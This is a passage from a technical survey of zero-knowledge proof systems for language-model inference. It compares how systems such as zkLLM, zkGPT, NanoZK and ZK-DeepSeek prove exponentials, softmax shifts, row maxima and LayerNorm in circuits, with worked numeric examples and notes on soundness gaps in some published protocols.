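An exponential then takes about 44 multiplications: 10 for range checks on the digits, 10 for the lookups, 4 for the products and 20 for the truncations. The range checks appear redundant, because a lookup already restricts each digit to the 4,096 inputs of its table. Removing them lowers the total to 34.

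Liang and colleagues avoid truncation by giving each table its own scale, so that the product of these scales is the output scale. In the example, two tables at scale 16 would produce an output at scale 256. The factors would be 2 and 12, and their product, 24, would represent 0.0938. This is less accurate than the 25 obtained by truncation, because the factors have fewer bits. Larger table scales reduce the error but lengthen the output. Their circuit multiplies at most three table values per exponential, and one sumcheck covers the whole product for all attention heads of a layer.

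### Digits that need no table

Most entries in the tables for high digits are 0. In the protocol of Hao and colleagues, with 12 fractional bits, the lowest digit holds the fractional part of x, and the next digit holds a whole number from 0 to 4,095. At scale 4,096, e⁻⁹ is about 0.5, which their encoding rounds down to 0, so the second digit's table has only nine positive entries, those for 0 to 8. The three remaining digits count multiples of 4,096 or more. Each of their tables has a single positive entry, the one for 0, and is used only to prove that a very large x has an exponential of 0.

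Liang and colleagues let each digit have its own base, as in a time written in hours, minutes and seconds. The top digit saturates, so inputs beyond a certain size all get the same factor. The lowest digits change the exponential by less than the output can represent, so the circuit gives them no factor. It still range-checks them, because a low digit of unlimited size would let the prover choose the higher digits freely. *zkLLM* also treats its highest and lowest digits separately. Liang and colleagues' tables also account for the input's scale and the division by √d in the attention formula, so neither needs a separate step.

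### Powers of two

A binary computer can halve a number by shifting its bits one place to the right. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses this to replace one of the tables. The method belongs to ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the language model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It rewrites e⁻ˣ as a power of two with exponent −x · log₂ e, then handles the whole part of the exponent by shifting and the fractional part by lookup. For x = 37/16, with 8 fractional bits and a table of 16 entries, the steps are:

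1. **Change the base.** At scale 256, x is 592 and log₂ e is 369. Their product, brought back to scale 256, is 853, which stands for 3.33.
2. **Split the exponent.** Since 853 = 3 · 256 + 85, the value to compute is 2⁻³ · 2^(−85/256).
3. **Look up the fraction.** The top four bits of 85 form the number 5. Entry 5 of the table is 2^(−5/16) at scale 256, which is 206.
4. **Shift.** Moving 206 three places to the right leaves 25, or 0.0977.

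The third step drops the lower bits of the fraction, which makes the looked-up value too large by up to 4.4% with 16 table entries and 0.07% with 1,024. The final shift rounds down, which partly offsets this error.

The last step is harder in a circuit than on a processor because the number of places to shift is secret, whereas rescaling a product divides by a public power of two. The circuit has to obtain 2³ from the secret 3, for instance with another small table, and prove that the remainder is smaller than 2³. Wang gives the arithmetic for each step but not the equations that enforce it, so the method's gate count can't be compared with those of the other methods.

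This encoding assumes that x is not negative, and only the integer length limits how large x can be. If x is very large, the shift moves every bit out and leaves 0. ZK-DeepSeek uses this when it cuts attention rows into fixed-length segments. It fills unused positions with a large negative score, whose exponential is 0. The sigmoid function, which the model uses elsewhere, needs exponentials of both positive and negative numbers. When the exponent is positive, the method shifts left, so the result grows with the input, and the integer length limits how large it can get.

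### Straight lines between table entries

*NanoZK*, by a different Wang (2026), keeps its exponential table short by storing only some of the values and interpolating linearly between them, which takes one multiplication and one addition. According to an appendix, the implemented table has 1,024 entries, evenly spaced from −8 to 0. At the system's input precision, a complete table over that range would have 16,384 entries and, together with the other tables, would not fit into the circuit. The main text describes a table with 65,536 entries for inputs from −8 to 8, but according to the appendix that number counts the possible outputs.

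This method also splits the input into digits. The upper bits select a table entry and the lowest four bits give the position on the line, so the line replaces the low digit's table. The input −37/16 is one of the 1,024 entries, so it needs no line. Elsewhere, the line differs from the exponential by at most 0.0000076 according to the error formula in the appendix, although the figure printed there is 0.000025. Both are smaller than one step of the input.

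The main weakness is the limited input range. Wang's *NanoZK* treats every input below −8 as −8, so no exponential falls below e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The system finds the maximum of rows with up to 256 scores. If one score in a row of 256 is far above the rest, the other 255 tokens together receive about 8% of the attention instead of almost none. The padding in Wang's ZK-DeepSeek would also fail in NanoZK, because even an extremely low score would get an exponential of at least e⁻⁸.

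### Repeated squaring and polynomials

An exponential can also do without a table. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *zkVC*, replace e⁻ˣ by

(1 − x/2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ)

for inputs up to a fixed threshold, and by 0 beyond it. The paper calls this a Taylor series, but it is the limit formula for the exponential, which becomes exact as n grows. The circuit divides x by 2ⁿ, subtracts the result from 1 and squares n times. For x = 37/16 and n = 4, it starts from 219/256 and reaches 0.0823 after four squarings, which is 17% too low. With n = 8 the result is 0.0980, about 1% too low. The relative error is roughly x²/2ⁿ⁺¹, so each further squaring halves it, but doubling x makes it four times as large.

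Squaring doubles the number of fractional bits. Starting from 12 bits, eight squarings would produce 3,072, far more than any field discussed here can hold, so the circuit has to truncate between squarings. Each squaring also doubles any relative rounding error from earlier steps, so with n squarings the starting value needs about n more bits of precision than the result.

The threshold is essential because the formula stops falling once x exceeds 2ⁿ. With n = 4 and x = 40, the base is −1.5 and its sixteenth power is 657, while the exponential is practically 0. Without the threshold, a token with a very low score could dominate the row. Zhang and colleagues prove the comparison with the threshold by splitting numbers into bits, the kind of work digit tables were meant to avoid.

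The formula is itself a polynomial, and although its degree is 256 for n = 8, evaluating it takes only eight multiplications. Wang's *NanoZK* compares its tables with ordinary polynomials of degree 7. It objects that high powers need wide range checks, since 6⁷ is already about 280,000, and that each value takes seven multiplications instead of one lookup. It also objects that softmax is a quotient, which a polynomial matches poorly. This last objection is weak against a circuit that approximates only the exponential and proves the division separately. *NanoZK* also lists *zkGPT* among the polynomial systems, but *zkGPT* looks up its exponentials in a table and uses a polynomial only for GELU, an activation function outside attention. Any polynomial fitted to an interval eventually grows without bound outside it, so it needs a threshold, as *zkVC* does.

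### Input ranges compared

| Encoding | Accepted x (shift minus score) | Exponential tables | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 0 to 65,535 as an integer | one, 65,536 entries | none |
| Hao and colleagues | 0 to (p − 1)/2 as an integer | five, 4,096 entries each | recombination, four products, two to four truncations |
| Liang and colleagues | not negative, same factor for all large top digits | one for each digit that affects the output | recombination, range checks on low digits, one product |
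| Wang's ZK-DeepSeek | not negative, limited only by integer length | one, for fractional powers of two | product with log₂ e, two splits, shift by a secret number of places |
| Wang's *NanoZK* | 0 to 8, larger values count as 8 | one, 1,024 entries | straight line between entries |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 to a threshold, larger values give 0 | none | comparison, division by 2ⁿ, n squarings with truncations |

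## Does the proof have to establish the largest score in each row?

A table for e⁻ˣ covers only x ≥ 0, where x is the shift minus the score, so the shift must be at least as large as every score in the row. Ordinary software shifts by the largest score to prevent overflow, since e⁸⁹ already exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 · 10³⁸. This shift also keeps the row sum above zero, because the largest exponential is exactly 1 even if all the others round to zero.

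Circuits run into overflow with much smaller numbers. *ZKTorch* subtracts the maximum because the exponentials of raw scores could leave the range of its lookup table. Suppose the scores lie between −50 and 50. At 12 fractional bits, e⁵⁰ takes 85 bits, which a 61-bit field cannot hold. Subtracting the maximum makes every exponential at most 1. A score can still be up to 100 below the maximum, but the table can stop at about 9 below, because beyond that every exponential rounds to 0. A table for raw scores cannot drop small exponentials in this way, because a row whose scores are all near −20 would lose all of them.

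### Two checks for a maximum

Hao and colleagues have the prover supply the maximum M as advice. They spell out the proof for max-pooling, an operation in image classifiers that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and their softmax uses the same maximum. For scores z₁ to zₙ, the circuit checks that

- M − zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, so no score exceeds M
- (M − z₁) · (M − z₂) · … · (M − zₙ) = 0, so M is one of the scores

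The product check works because a product is zero modulo a prime only if one of its factors is zero. Modulo 100, the factors 4 and 25 would also pass, although neither is zero.

If a row has the scores 3, 7 and 5 in the field modulo 101, the correct M = 7 gives the differences 4, 0 and 2, whose product is 0. Without the inequalities, the prover could claim M = 5, because the differences 2, −2 and 0 also have product 0. The circuit would then need e² for the highest score. Without the product check, the prover could claim M = 10, because the differences 7, 3 and 5 are all positive. Their product is 105, or 4 modulo 101, which is nonzero because 10 is not in the row.

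Both checks rely on the scores being small compared with the field's prime. With the scores 40 and −40 modulo 101, where 0 to 50 count as non-negative, the true maximum fails because 40 − (−40) = 80 counts as −21. The false claim M = −40 passes because −40 − 40 = −80 counts as 21. These errors cannot occur if every score is below a quarter of the prime in absolute value, which in a 61-bit field with 12 fractional bits allows scores up to about 10¹⁴.

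Verifying the largest of n scores in a row takes n comparisons and n − 1 multiplications. Each comparison takes 12 multiplications for numbers of five digits, so a row of 256 scores takes 3,327 multiplications in total. Computing a running maximum in the circuit would take one fewer comparison, but each comparison would have to output a bit that selects the larger number. Hao and colleagues measured 18.9 microseconds for a comparison with such an output and 14.3 for one that only verifies a claim. Proving the maximum of four numbers took 93 microseconds, slightly more than proving one exponential.

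Softmax doesn't need most of this work, because its exponentials already reject negative inputs. In the 61-bit field of Hao and colleagues, the digits of x cannot represent a negative number, so the comparisons are redundant. Only the product check adds a constraint, and it takes 255 multiplications for 256 scores. Max-pooling has no exponentials, so it needs the comparisons.

### The size of the row sum

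Subtracting the maximum also limits the divisor in softmax. With 12 fractional bits, each exponential is at most 2¹², so 256 of them add up to at most 2²⁰. Hao and colleagues conclude that the division only has to handle 20 bits. This is one bit too few if all 256 scores are equal, as when the query vector is zero. The sum is then exactly 2²⁰, a 21-bit number, and an honest prover would find no matching row in the table that normalizes the divisor. Allowing 21 bits fixes this.

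The sum also has a lower limit, since the largest score alone contributes 1. In *Sable*, where Solberg gives the exponentials 10 fractional bits, the sum is at least 2¹⁰. The division circuit depends on this limit because it range-checks the power of two that normalizes the sum, and no permitted power fits a sum below 2¹⁰. At the upper end, *Sable* has the same gap as the 20-bit division, but only for a row of 2²⁰ equal scores, and the longest sequence proved with it has 16,384 tokens.

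### A shift above the maximum

Over the real numbers, the product check would be unnecessary because any shift cancels in the quotient. *VeriLoRA* bases its softmax proof on this cancellation. With integers, the cancellation is only approximate because smaller exponentials keep fewer digits after rounding.

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exact attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At an output scale of 256, different shifts give these results:

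| Shift | Exponentials | Row sum | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the maximum) | 256, 94, 35 | 385 | 0.665, 0.244, 0.091 |
| 5 | 13, 5, 2 | 20 | 0.650, 0.250, 0.100 |
| 7 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 |
| 8 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined |

A shift of 9 is the easiest to catch. It makes the divisor zero, so the inequality for a rounded quotient becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ −1 and no proof exists. (A circuit that only checked whether weight times sum equals the exponential would accept any weights.) A shift of 8 is more dangerous because it passes the exponential lookups and the division but moves all the attention to one token. Rounding can also erase differences between scores. Two scores 0.5 apart should get weights of 0.62 and 0.38, but if the shift puts them at x = 5.3 and x = 5.8, both exponentials round to 1 and the weights are equal.

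Clipping the inputs removes the safeguard of a zero sum. If a circuit treats every x above 8 as 8, a shift of 10 would give all three scores the exponential e⁻⁸ and a weight of one third each, and with enough fractional bits the division would succeed. In Wang's *NanoZK*, a separate gate subtracts the maximum before the exponential lookups.

### What an approximate maximum requires

A circuit can accept a shift that is only close to the maximum, as long as no score exceeds the shift and the row's exponentials sum to at least the output scale. The exponential table already ensures the first condition, and the second takes one range check per row. An honest prover who uses the maximum always passes.

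This lower limit keeps the shift close to the maximum. If the shift exceeds the maximum by c, each of the n exponentials is at most e⁻ᶜ, so apart from rounding, their sum can reach 1 only if c is at most ln n. For 256 scores, ln n is about 5.5. In the example, the limit on c is tighter because the other two scores contribute little. A shift of 2.4 passes, with exponentials of 172, 63 and 23 and a sum of 258, while a shift of 3 gives a sum of 142 and fails.

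The limit also bounds the error. Rounding changes each exponential by at most half a unit, so an attention weight w is off by at most (1 + n·w)/2 divided by the row sum. The smallest possible row sum is the same as with the exact maximum, so the worst-case error bound is also the same. At a shift of 2.4, the weights are 0.667, 0.244 and 0.089, all within 0.002 of the exact values. A shift of 2 produces different weights, and the circuit accepts both sets. If the proof has to establish one particular integer result, it needs the exact maximum or some other rule that fixes the shift.

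One such rule would be to shift every row by a public constant at least as large as every possible score, which leaves the prover nothing to choose. But if scores range from −50 to 50 and the shift is always 50, the exponentials in a row of low scores can be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰. Keeping 12 significant bits of them takes about 156 fractional bits. A 254-bit field has room for such numbers, but the range checks in the division would be correspondingly longer.

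### How current systems fix the shift

Although the division in *Sable* already provides the sum check, Solberg proves the exact maximum because the system has to reproduce an integer model bit for bit. The exponential table is used to prove that no score exceeds M, since its 2²³ entries cover every possible difference between two scores. Proving that M is one of the scores is harder than usual because the prover never commits to the scores. Sumcheck reduces claims about them to claims about the queries and keys, so the circuit has no list of scores in which to look up M.

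The prover therefore identifies the key that produced the maximum:

1. It commits to the position of that key and to a copy of the key.
2. A lookup argument shows that the copy matches the key at that position.
3. Sumcheck shows that M is the product of the query and the copied key.
4. Two range checks show that the query is allowed to attend to that position.

Without the last step, a prover could pick a later token, which the query must ignore, with a higher score and so use a shift above the true maximum. For keys with 128 entries, the prover commits to 130 values per row and attention head, plus 128 per key. Those counts do not depend on the row's length. The product check would take up to 16,383 multiplications for one row of *Sable*'s longest sequence.

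Elsewhere, *Sable* selects an entry of a row by its position in binary. If the entries are 3 and 7, a bit b selects 3 · (1 − b) + 7b = 3 + 4b. The circuit must also prove that b is 0 or 1. Otherwise b = 2 would select 11, and the prover could select any number by choosing a suitable field element. Solberg uses this method to prove a rounding exponent, where one selected entry per row is enough. In attention, the method would require a weighted sum over the whole row of scores, so Solberg uses the copied key instead.

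In *zkGPT*, Qu and colleagues make the maximum of each row a separate constraint, because merging it into the exponential would require a table over entire rows. They do not explain how the circuit proves this constraint. Their exponential table guarantees that the shift is not too small, but a circuit that relied on the table alone would still accept the shift of 8 from the example.

Benno and colleagues say that *Jolt Atlas* handles softmax through lookups. Its list of supported operations includes sums and means along a row but no maximum, although its comparison and selection operations could compute one.

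In Wang's ZK-DeepSeek, the prover subtracts the maximum for numerical stability, but the description of softmax includes no check of that maximum. This gap is more serious for long rows, which the system cuts into segments of 32 scores, proving each segment separately and merging the proofs. It accumulates the partial row sum and fingerprints of the inputs and outputs from each segment, but the description does not mention a shared maximum. The shift cancels only if the whole row uses the same shift. Suppose two tokens in different segments both have a score of 2, and the other scores in the row are negligible. If one segment used a shift of 2 and the other a shift of 5, the exponentials at scale 256 would be 256 and 13, and the tokens would get weights of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.5 each.

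The published test of ZK-DeepSeek had only 24 scores per row, so each row fitted into one segment. For longer rows, the system could get the maximum from a component it already uses to select experts. This component proves that one list is a copy of another sorted in ascending order, so the last entry is the maximum. For n scores, the proof takes n − 1 comparisons, plus a product over each list to show that both contain the same numbers.

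Liang and colleagues keep each row's shift secret and prove that it lies in a permitted range. The range limits how far off the shift can be without identifying the largest score. But the shift does not have to be the largest score. In *zkLLM*, Sun and colleagues use a shift that includes the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, so the attention weights add up to one without a division.

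## How does zkLLM prove softmax without a division or a maximum?

Subtracting a number from every score in a row divides every exponential by the same factor, so a well-chosen shift can take over the division in softmax. That shift is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials:

s = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

If s is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials in a row, then exp(zᵢ − s) equals exp(zᵢ) divided by that sum, which is the attention weight. zkAttn, the attention protocol of Sun and colleagues, uses this shift in every row. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials 7.389, 2.718 and 1 add up to 11.107, whose logarithm is 2.4076. Subtracting this from the scores gives −0.4076, −1.4076 and −2.4076. Their exponentials are the attention weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which add up to one.

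The same shift makes the row maximum unnecessary. A sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, so s is never below the highest score, and it exceeds that score by at most ln n. Every exponent is therefore zero or negative, as the exponential tables require. This remains true after s is rounded, because the scores are integers in the circuit and the integer nearest to s can't be lower than the highest score.

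Proving that the shift s is correct would require n exponentials and a logarithm, which is harder than proving the softmax that s is meant to simplify. The prover therefore computes s in ordinary arithmetic and commits to it, and the circuit checks that the attention weights in the row add up to one instead of checking the logarithm. Over the real numbers, only one shift would pass this check, because raising the shift by c multiplies the row sum by e⁻ᶜ. With integers, even an honest prover's weights rarely add up to exactly the output scale, which represents one, so the circuit accepts any row sum within a tolerance E of it. This leaves the prover a narrow range of shifts.

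A badly wrong shift fails this check. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, a shift of 8 gives a row sum of 0.0037. Shifting by the maximum score, 2, also fails because it gives a row sum of 1.503.

### The lookup argument

zkAttn relies on tlookup, a lookup argument that Sun and colleagues designed for large arrays of numbers. It tests the usual identity between two sums of fractions at a random point β, and it proves the fractions with sumcheck. For the earlier example, with S = (1, 3, 1) and T = (0, 1, 2, 3) modulo 101, the steps are:

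1. The prover commits to S and the counts m = (0, 2, 0, 1), and the verifier draws β = 10.
2. The prover commits to the inverses Aᵢ = 1/(β + Sᵢ), here (46, 70, 46), and Bⱼ = 1/(β + Tⱼ), here (91, 46, 59, 70).
3. Sumcheck proves that the sum of A equals the sum of m·B (both are 61), that every Aᵢ · (β + Sᵢ) is 1, and that every Bⱼ · (β + Tⱼ) is 1.

Without the last two conditions, the prover could commit to arbitrary numbers with the right sum. To prove all three conditions at once, the prover multiplies the error in the second by a random number α from the verifier and the error in the third by α², adds both to the error in the first, and shows that the total is zero. If any of the three errors is not zero, at most two values of α make the total zero.

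An honest prover can fail by chance. For example, if the verifier drew β = 98, then β + 3 would be zero modulo 101 and have no inverse. The probability of such a failure is at most about the table's length divided by the size of the field, and it never happened in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, who use a 254-bit field.

The main advantage of this design is that the prover can compute all the inverses independently, and sumcheck also divides well among the many cores of a GPU. Sun and colleagues contrast this with lookup arguments based on polynomials in one variable, which they describe as sequential. The protocol requires the lengths of the list and the table to be powers of two, with the table no longer than the list, so the total work is proportional to the list's length. For a text of 2,048 tokens, one attention head has about 4.2 million scores, 64 times the length of a table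 with 65,536 entries.

The paper first shows how to keep such tables short with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU's input comes from a matrix product and is still multiplied by an extra scale factor γ, which the circuit has to remove. A single table for both rescaling and ReLU would need an entry for every possible input before rescaling. The prover instead writes the input as γ·z′ + r, where z′ is the rounded quotient and r is a remainder between −γ/2 and γ/2 − 1. One lookup pairs z′ with max(z′, 0), and another checks that r is in range. If z′ and r have 16 bits each, the two tables have 131,072 entries in total, while the single table would have 4.3 billion. The first table also bounds z′, so the prover can't supply a quotient that wraps around the prime.

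### The protocol in order

zkAttn extends this splitting from two parts to K digits. The example below proves the row (2, 1, 0) with an input scale of 4,096, an output scale of 65,536 and four digits in base 64. From the highest to the lowest, the digits count multiples of 64, units, 64ths and 4,096ths.

1. **Set up the tables.** Prover and verifier agree on the bases, the scales and the tolerance E, here 2,000. Each digit gets a table of its permitted values, from 0 to 63. The tables for units and 64ths have a second column with the exponential of each value at scale 256. One more table lists the acceptable row sums, from 63,536 to 67,536. All of these tables are public, so the prover commits to them without hiding anything.
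2. **Shift the scores.** The scores are 8,192, 4,096 and 0. The shift is 9,861.55, which the prover rounds to 9,862. Subtracting each score from it gives x = 1,670, 5,766 and 9,862.
3. **Split into digits.** Since 1,670 = 26 · 64 + 6, the digits of the first number are 0, 0, 26 and 6. The other two differ from it only in the units digit, because the scores are whole units apart.
4. **Look up the factors.** The units digits 0, 1 and 2 give 256, 94 and 35. The 64ths digit, 26 in all three cases, gives 171.
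5. **Multiply.** The products of the factors are the attention weights. Each table has scale 256, and 256 · 256 is the output scale, so the products need no truncation.
6. **Add up the row.** The weights total 65,835, which is 299 above the output scale and within the tolerance.
7. **Commit.** The prover commits to the scores, the shifts, the digits, the factors, the weights and the row sums, before the verifier draws any random number.
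8. **Prove the lookups.** There is one for each digit, applied to the entire score matrix at once, and one for the list of row sums.
9. **Tie the values together.** A final sumcheck proves that the digits recombine to x, that x is the shift minus the score, that the weights are the products of the factors, and that the row sums are the sums of the weights.

| Score | x | Digits | Factors | Output | Attention weight |
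|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,670 | 0, 0, 26, 6 | 256 · 171 | 43,776 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 5,766 | 0, 1, 26, 6 | 94 · 171 | 16,074 | 0.245 |
| 0 | 9,862 | 0, 2, 26, 6 | 35 · 171 | 5,985 | 0.091 |

More than half of the surplus of 299 comes from rounding 170.5 to 171. A check for exactly 65,536 would have rejected this honestly computed row. A prover who used the maximum as the shift would get a row sum of 98,560, far outside the table. A shift below the maximum would fail earlier, at the third step. With a shift of 1.5, for example, x for the highest score is −0.5. The field encodes this as a number just below p, which four base-64 digits can't represent.

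The row-sum check relies on the other lookups to stop the prover from reaching an acceptable sum by wrapping around the 254-bit prime modulus. Those lookups ensure that every factor of a weight comes from a table, so no weight can exceed the output scale by much, and even a long row sums to far less than the prime.

The row-sum table has 2E + 1 entries, but tlookup requires a power of two, so the setup must pad the table. It can do this safely by repeating one of the legal entries. Padding with zeros, which Sun and colleagues suggest for arrays in general, would make a row sum of zero acceptable, and a prover could then set every entry in a row to zero by choosing a very large shift.

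The printed protocol also includes redundant lookups. It proves that every digit is in the table's first column and then, for each digit that has a factor, that the digit and factor form a row of the table. For those digits, the second proof implies the first, so one lookup per digit is enough.

### Sums and products in the final sumcheck

Two of the four relations in the last step, the recombination of the digits into x and the subtraction of the shift, require almost no work. Sumcheck represents each matrix as a polynomial, and adding matrices entry by entry adds their polynomials. To check either relation for every entry, the verifier only needs to compare the polynomials at one random point.

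For products, however, the verifier can't just multiply the factors' values at a random point. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4) have the polynomials 1 + X and 3 + X. The list of their products is (3, 8), with the polynomial 3 + 5X. Multiplying the first two polynomials gives 3 + 4X + X², which equals 3 + 5X only at X = 0 and X = 1. At X = 2, 3 + 4X + X² is 15 and 3 + 5X is 13.

To fix this, the prover writes the value at a random point u as a weighted sum over the entries. For a list of two entries, 3 and 8, the weights are 1 − u and u, so the value at u = 2 is −1 · 3 + 2 · 8 = 13. The prover runs sumcheck on this sum, with each entry expressed as the product of its factors. Each additional factor raises the degree of the sumcheck polynomials by one, so the prover must send one more number per round. Row sums also need a sumcheck, but only along the row.

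### Digits without an exponential

In the example, two of the four digits have no exponential table. The highest digit counts multiples of 64. If it isn't zero, the weight is at most e⁻⁶⁴, which rounds to zero at any practical scale. The table for this digit therefore returns 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for every other digit, and a 0 makes the whole product zero. The lowest digit changes the exponential by at most 1.5%, and by 0.15% in the example. zkAttn treats its factor as exactly 1 and only proves that the digit lies in its range.

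Sun and colleagues adopt both simplifications mainly for accuracy. The scales of the digit tables must multiply to the output scale, so a larger scale for one table leaves less precision for the others. A factor that is always 1, or only ever 0 or 1, needs no scale. In the example, the output scale of 65,536 is split between two tables, at 256 each. Splitting it among all four would leave 16 each, and e⁻², which is about 0.135, would become 2/16 (0.125) instead of 35/256 (0.137).

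The published experiments use K = 5 digits, each with a table of 2¹⁶ entries, and treat the three lowest digits as a factor of one. These numbers follow from the scale of the scores. The inputs and weights of the model have scale 2¹⁶. A query is the product of an input and a weight matrix, so its scale is 2³², and so is that of a key. Their product has scale 2⁶⁴. Other systems would bring it back to a smaller scale before softmax, with a truncation for every score. In zkAttn the digits do this work:

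| Digits | What they count | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| three lowest, 48 bits | parts of a score smaller than 2⁻¹⁶ | range check, factor of one |
| fourth, 16 bits | multiples of 2⁻¹⁶ below 1 | table of exponentials |
| fifth, 16 bits | whole numbers up to 65,535 | table of exponentials |

Ignoring the lowest 48 bits changes an attention weight by at most 0.0015%. A test for zero isn't enough for the fifth digit in this setting, because two scores that differ by a few units can both have noticeable weights. The scores are the raw products of queries and keys, and the tables account for the division by √d, so for vectors of length 128 a difference of 1 in the raw score lowers the weight by only about 8%. A test for zero would be useful if the tables were shorter and the highest digit represented larger multiples.

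An 80-bit score fits in a single field element only because the field is so large. In a 31-bit field, the prover would first have to rescale the queries and keys.

### The work for one score matrix

For an m×n score matrix, the prover's time and memory are proportional to K·m·n. Earlier systems split every score into bits, which takes work at least proportional to m·n·log₂ B, where B is the number of values that x can take. With K = 5 digits and B = 2⁸⁰, each score needs 5 values instead of 80. For one attention head and 2,048 tokens, that is 21 million values instead of 336 million.

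The saving is smaller than this factor of 16 because the prover commits to 14 values per score: the score itself, its five digits, two factors, the attention weight, and an inverse for each of the five digit lookups. Using fewer digits would reduce this number, but the tables would grow quickly. With a single digit, the table would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

The row-sum check takes only one lookup per row, or 2,048 for this head, whereas a division would take at least one additional check for each of the 4.2 million weights. The prover also doesn't need to show that any score is the largest in its row.

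### Sigmoid, SwiGLU and GELU

Softmax also occurs outside attention in a less obvious form. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is the first entry of a softmax over two scores:

sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + exp(0))

The second entry is sigmoid(−z). For z = 2, the shift is ln(e² + 1) = 2.1269, and the two exponentials are 0.881 and 0.119. A circuit can therefore prove sigmoid with zkAttn by treating each input as a row of two scores, z and 0, and using tables that omit the division by √d. The row-sum check then tests whether the two values add up to one. This avoids a table with an entry for every possible input but requires proving two exponentials per value.

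Sun and colleagues derive two common activation functions from sigmoid. SwiGLU takes two inputs and is defined as

SwiGLU(z, z′) = z · sigmoid(βz) · z′

where β is a parameter of the function. Once sigmoid is available, only multiplications and rescaling remain. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The normal distribution has no such simple link to softmax, so the protocol uses the approximation z · sigmoid(1.702z). At z = 2 this gives 1.936, while the exact value is 1.954. The circuit proves the approximation, so the proof matches the original model only as closely as the approximation does.

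### Two later versions of the protocol

Two systems from 2026 build on zkAttn, and their papers describe the softmax proof as follows:

| | Sun and colleagues | *VeriLoRA* | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | logarithm of the sum of exponentials | the same | secret, proved to lie in a range |
| Digits | one lookup each | one lookup each | one lookup each |
| Product of factors | sumcheck | lookup | sumcheck |
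| Row-sum check | yes | none described | none described |
| SwiGLU or its sigmoid part | from softmax | direct table | direct table |

*VeriLoRA* adopts the shift and the digits almost unchanged, including the five tables of 2¹⁶ entries and the total scale of about 2⁶⁴. It applies them to fine-tuning, where the model uses the attention weights to compute its output and their transpose to compute the gradient that updates the value matrix. The paper's three conditions for a correct softmax, on the digits, their exponentials and the product, prove that each output is the exponential of the shifted score, but they don't connect the shift to the row. In zkAttn that connection comes entirely from the row sum, so a proof with only these three conditions would allow any shift that is at least the highest score.

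The omission may be only in the write-up, which is imprecise elsewhere too. As printed, the digit tables contain e⁻ˣ rounded down to a whole number, with no output scale, so they would hold 1 for the digit 0 and 0 for every other digit. A softmax computed from them would be useless. The implementation presumably includes the missing scales, and it could also include a row-sum check.

The change in how the product is handled is less fortunate. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, already defines the product as a lookup in a table of all possible products, which covers 2³² combinations for two 16-bit factors. The list that the prover looks up also contains the product of the two secret factors, so the verifier would first need a proof that this product is correct. Sumcheck can prove this directly, without a table, which makes the lookup redundant.

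*VeriLoRA* handles SwiGLU with the approach from the ReLU example. The prover splits the input into a quotient and a remainder and looks up the quotient together with the function's value. A second such table covers the derivative, which is required for fine-tuning but not for inference. The reduction to softmax would not give the derivative directly, though the circuit could compute it from the sigmoid with a few multiplications.

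Liang and colleagues keep more of the original structure. Their main change is to use one argument for all attention heads of a layer, so the prover doesn't repeat the fixed work for each head. For a model with 32 heads and a text of 512 tokens, a single product check covers 2²³, or 8.4 million, attention weights. Each activation function has a direct table of inputs and outputs with only 4,096 entries, so deriving the function from softmax would save nothing.

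Their description of softmax has the same gap as *VeriLoRA*'s. It requires a shift that makes every score zero or negative, and it gives the product of the table values as the output, without a division. This output is a softmax only if the shift is the logarithm of the sum of exponentials. If the prover used the maximum instead, the row (2, 1, 0) would get the weights 1, 0.368 and 0.135. The range proof for the shift doesn't rule out the maximum, since a range wide enough for every row's correct shift generally also contains the row's maximum. A row-sum lookup like the one in zkAttn would rule it out, and would add only one lookup per row.

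## How are LayerNorm and RMSNorm proved?

LayerNorm divides every entry of a token's vector by the vector's standard deviation. The shift that replaces the division in zkAttn doesn't work here, because LayerNorm contains no exponential. A LayerNorm circuit has to prove a square root and a division for every token, usually several times per layer.

Batch normalization in image classifiers avoids this work because its mean and standard deviation are fixed after training. Suppose a layer computes 3x + 5, and the stored mean and standard deviation are 1 and 2. Normalizing the output gives (3x + 5 − 1)/2, or 1.5x + 2. The provider can change the weights from 3 and 5 to 1.5 and 2 before committing to them, so the circuit needs no normalization.

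In LayerNorm, only the gain γ and the bias β are fixed in advance. If a matrix product follows, the provider could merge γ and β into it in the same way, but the proof would still have to cover the square root and the division.

### Work per row and per entry

Qu and colleagues start from a version of LayerNorm that rounds after each of five steps. For s tokens of width d, it takes 3s + 2sd roundings:

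| Step | Roundings |
|---|---|
| mean of the row | s |
| variance of the row | s |
| standard deviation, the root of the variance | s |
| each entry minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | sd |
| gain, bias and change of scale | sd |

Every rounding needs its own inequality with range checks, and these checks are the bottleneck in *zkGPT*. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has vectors of width 768. For 32 tokens, the steps per row need 96 roundings and the steps per entry need 49,152.

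Qu and colleagues reduce the number of roundings with a technique they call constraint fusion. They leave intermediate results unrounded and substitute their exact formulas into later ones, such as the formula for the mean into the formula for the variance. They round only the standard deviation, once per row, and the output, once per entry, so the total falls from 3s + 2sd to s + sd. In the GPT-2 example, it falls from 49,248 to 24,608. Merging the mean and variance into the standard deviation saves only 64 roundings, and merging the last two steps saves the other 24,576.

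### The fused variance relation

Let S be the sum of the n inputs in a row. The mean is S/n, so each input deviates from it by (n·xᵢ − S)/n. Squaring these deviations and averaging them gives

variance = Σ(n·xᵢ − S)² / n³

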